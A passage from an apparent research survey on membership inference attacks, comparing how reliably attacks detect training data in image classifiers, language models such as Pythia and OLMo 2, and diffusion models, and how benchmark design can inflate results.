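An attack that flags a member in half of all retrained models has a TPR of 50% on that member. Although its decisions resemble coin flips, Aerni and colleagues would call an image with that TPR badly exposed, provided the attack rarely flagged it in models trained without it. At the same 2% FPR, the attack's decisions resembled coin flips for only 0.03% of non-members, so a text that it flags in half the models is very likely to be a member. But an attacker with one released model cannot observe this pattern, and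 whether that model exposes a particular text depends heavily on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez found much the same for images near LiRA's threshold.

How easily a text can be detected depends partly on when it happens to come up during training. In the 140-million-parameter model, texts from late in training were generally easier to detect than those from early on. This matters less on CIFAR-10, where every image comes up in each epoch.

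### Why cheaper attacks fail on large models

Most attacks on large language models do not use reference models, because training them takes so much compute. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models' training set, the Pile, combines text from many sources.

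The simplest attack used only the model's loss on a text. Others compared that loss with the loss of one unrelated language model, with the text's compressed length, or with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. Another averaged the loss over only the least likely tokens. Against the 12-billion-parameter model, the attacks had AUCs of 51.1% to 55.8% on the Pile as a whole. Code from GitHub was the main exception, with AUCs of up to 71.7% on one of the smaller models.

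Duan and colleagues could not tell whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest both were true, since LiRA did better on the models they attacked but still had limited success after one epoch of training.

#### When a non-member is mostly copied

Shared passages also make membership harder to define. Duan and colleagues measured the share of each non-member's seven-word sequences that also appeared in the training set. The average was 39.3% for scientific papers from arXiv and 76.9% for GitHub code. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss attack's AUC on arXiv rose from 52.7% to 78.7%. The AUC rose because the selection had made the non-members unlike the members, not because the attack had improved.

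When the researchers replaced a single token in a text from the training set with a random one, the loss attack classified none of the altered texts as members, even at a threshold that allowed a 10% false positive rate. That result is correct under the usual definition of membership, because the altered texts were not in the training set. But a text with one token changed would still contain nearly all of the original's private information.

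CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem, since only about 3% of its test images have near-copies in the training set.

### Attacks that detect the date or topic

Some attacks on language models appeared to work well because of how researchers had chosen the non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. The later articles cannot have been in an older model's training set, but they also mention different people and events.

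*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the WikiMIA benchmark by Das and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on the words in each article. Without using any language model, the classifier had a true positive rate of 94.7% at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best published attack on the benchmark. That attack's success therefore could not show that a model had leaked anything.

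Duan and colleagues measured how much a difference in dates between members and non-members can inflate an attack's AUC. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack that used a second language model had an AUC of 57.9% when the Wikipedia members and non-members came from the same period, and 79.6% when the non-members were written from August 2023 onwards.

Removing duplicates can cause a similar fault. Suppose a developer removes duplicates within the training set but compares the held-out set only with the training data. If a rare document has two copies, deduplication removes one when both fall in the training set but keeps both when they fall in the held-out set. Members and non-members then differ slightly even though the original split was random. According to Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only the words in the documents reached an AUC of up to 86% on parts of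 a benchmark that removed duplicates this way.

Training on a random half of a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images avoids both faults, because only chance determines which images the model trains on. Most language-model developers do not hold back a random half of their data, and outsiders cannot create such a split after training.

#### A fair split from the order of training

Wang and colleagues found another way to separate members from non-members for models whose developers publish their training data, its order and saved versions from partway through training. Texts used before a version was saved are members, and texts used afterwards are non-members. If the developer shuffled the data before training, this split is random.

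On such a split of the Pile, classifiers that used only the text had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%, so the split was fair. Six published attacks on five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters were also close to chance, with AUCs between 48.7% and 51.3%. None of the six used reference models, so the result does not rule out leakage that LiRA could detect.

### A coin-flip test on a current training recipe

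Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, brought the membership game closer to the way developers train a real model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its data and training recipe. The experiment had three steps:

1. They paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one member from each pair.
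2. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official training, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents.
3. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

The institute's model served as a nearly perfect OUT model, which no real attacker would have. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unused documents, with each member included once. The last column shows how many matched pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data.

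| Comparison model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 56.6% | – |
| Published version from before the last stage | 60.3% | 87 |
| Model trained on the official data in a different order | 74.5% | 14 |
| The institute's matching model | 76.7% | 13 |

Even with the matching model, the attack found only 3.8% of members at a 1% FPR and 0.19% at a 0.1% FPR. At the lower FPR, it correctly identified about nine documents and wrongly flagged about five. Adjusting for the score's variation between tokens within each document raised the share of members found to 8.8% and 2.94%, but barely changed the AUC.

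Detection was much easier for some types of text than for others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a 1% FPR, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. These rates are less precise because each threshold depends on only a few false alarms.

#### Repeated and forgotten documents

Banaei and colleagues also included some arXiv papers several times. The TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. Each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear. It supports the view that language models leak less largely because they train only once on each text.

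Later training also erased much of the evidence. The researchers measured how much training on a document increased its probability under the model. By the end, at most 21% of the peak effect remained for documents from roughly the first sixth of this stage, compared with about 82% for those from the last sixth. Subsequently training the model to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place.

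#### Similar documents and whole collections

Training on some arXiv papers also raised the probability the model gave to other arXiv papers. This increase was nearly twice the extra increase from training on a particular paper. An attacker who compared the target with a good reference model, but had no non-member arXiv papers, could therefore wrongly conclude that the target was trained on a paper when it was only trained on similar ones. The coin flips prevented this error because both documents in a pair came from the same source.

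Evidence from single documents was weak, but it strengthened quickly when documents were combined. A publisher may therefore have a better chance of finding out whether a developer used its archive than an author has with one article. The publisher would still need a suitable reference model and comparable documents that the developer had certainly not used.

### Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10

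Image generators allow a closer comparison with ResNet-18 because researchers can train them on the same pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its loss on an image measures how badly it predicts the added noise, so each image has a different loss at each noise level.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), another team led by Nicholas Carlini trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with LiRA. The attack worked best at fairly low noise levels, because the prediction is easy for any image when there is too little noise and hard for every image when there is too much.

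| Model trained on half of CIFAR-10 | Version of LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | With altered copies | 8.4% | under 20% |
| Diffusion model | Basic | 7% | 71% |
| Diffusion model | With mirror images and repeated noise | 44% | – |

The fairest comparison at a 0.1% FPR is between the true-positive rates of 8.4% for classifiers and 44% for diffusion models, since both attacks used altered copies of each image. The diffusion models leaked about five times as much, even though the attack on them used only 16 shadow models and the attack on classifiers used 256. The researchers suggest that longer training is part of the reason. Another reason may be that a diffusion model outputs a value for each colour channel of every pixel, which gives an attacker far more to measure than a classifier's ten class confidences.

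The attacker needs more access than a public image generator normally gives, because they must choose the noise and read the model's prediction of it.

As the models trained further and their pictures improved, the TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Rahmani and colleagues' ResNet-18 checkpoints followed the same pattern: the most accurate checkpoint leaked the most. The easiest images to detect were again very unusual. The hardest were all duplicates, because a model trained without one copy could still have trained on the other.

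Diffusion models can also reproduce their training images. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports finding near-copies of 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset, among about a million generated images.

#### Calibration without shadow models

Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, correct for an image's difficulty using only the target model. A difficult image tends to have a high loss at every noise level, while training on an image affects its loss mainly at some levels. They therefore take the logarithm of the loss at a chosen level and subtract the average log loss at one lower and one higher level.

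Suppose an intricate picture has log-losses of −2.0, −2.6 and −2.8 at the three levels. The middle value minus the mean of the outer two is −2.6 − (−2.4) = −0.2, and this dip suggests that the model trained on the picture. A plain picture with log-losses of −3.0, −3.4 and −3.8 gives 0. A single loss threshold would wrongly rank the plain picture as the more likely training image because its loss is lower.

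The next table shows the TPR at a 1% FPR. Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 contain larger and more varied pictures than CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 7.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Best earlier attack tested | 30.9% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Calibration across noise levels | 62.3% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The attacks rank in the same order on all three datasets, but the share of members the best attack identified was at least five times as large on CIFAR-10 as on either of the others. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would have exaggerated the method's strength.

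### Stable Diffusion and other large generators

Joseph and Hoshen also attacked versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, that had been fine-tuned on three smaller datasets. They identified 96.6% to 99.8% of the fine-tuning images at a 1% FPR by comparing each image's loss before and after fine-tuning. The same kind of comparison worked poorly on OLMo 2. The difference is probably because developers usually repeat fine-tuning images many times. The Stable Diffusion result also differs sharply from the findings on image classifiers, where fine-tuning a pretrained network usually reduced leakage.

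Detecting the training data of a large generator is harder. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports an attack that generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion and identified 94 as near-copies of training images. The team had targeted images with many duplicates, and most of those it recovered appeared at least 100 times in the training data. It found no copies when it targeted the 10,000 most unusual images. Large models can also expose rare images, however. From Imagen, a larger Google model, the team recovered three of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in the training set.

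*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the generated images. Its AUC on an early version of Stable Diffusion was 66.1%, which is above chance but does not show that the attack can identify any image as training data with few false alarms.

### Which methods and numbers carry over

Calibrating attacks to each example's difficulty has carried over best. It improved attacks on GPT-2, OLMo 2 and diffusion models, although researchers estimated difficulty in different ways.

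Shadow models also still work, but the training they require limits who can use them. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes retraining as the main obstacle to routine large-scale audits. A single reference model may be enough if it is very similar to the target. On OLMo 2, the reference model trained in a different order gave 92% of the matching model's advantage over guessing, but it was trained on the developer's exact data, which most attackers could not obtain. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes training an attack classifier on existing fine-tuned models, whose training data are known. This returns to Shokri and colleagues' original idea but avoids training new shadow models.

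Reporting the TPR at a low FPR matters even more when members are rare. Banaei and colleagues' basic attack had a respectable AUC of 76.7%. But if only 0.2% of the documents tested were members, fewer than one in 100 of the documents it flagged at a 1% FPR would be members.

The leakage rates do not carry over to language and image-generating models. The 8.4% measured on CIFAR-10 classifiers is far above the rate for documents that OLMo 2 trained on once, and far below the rate for diffusion models trained on the same images.
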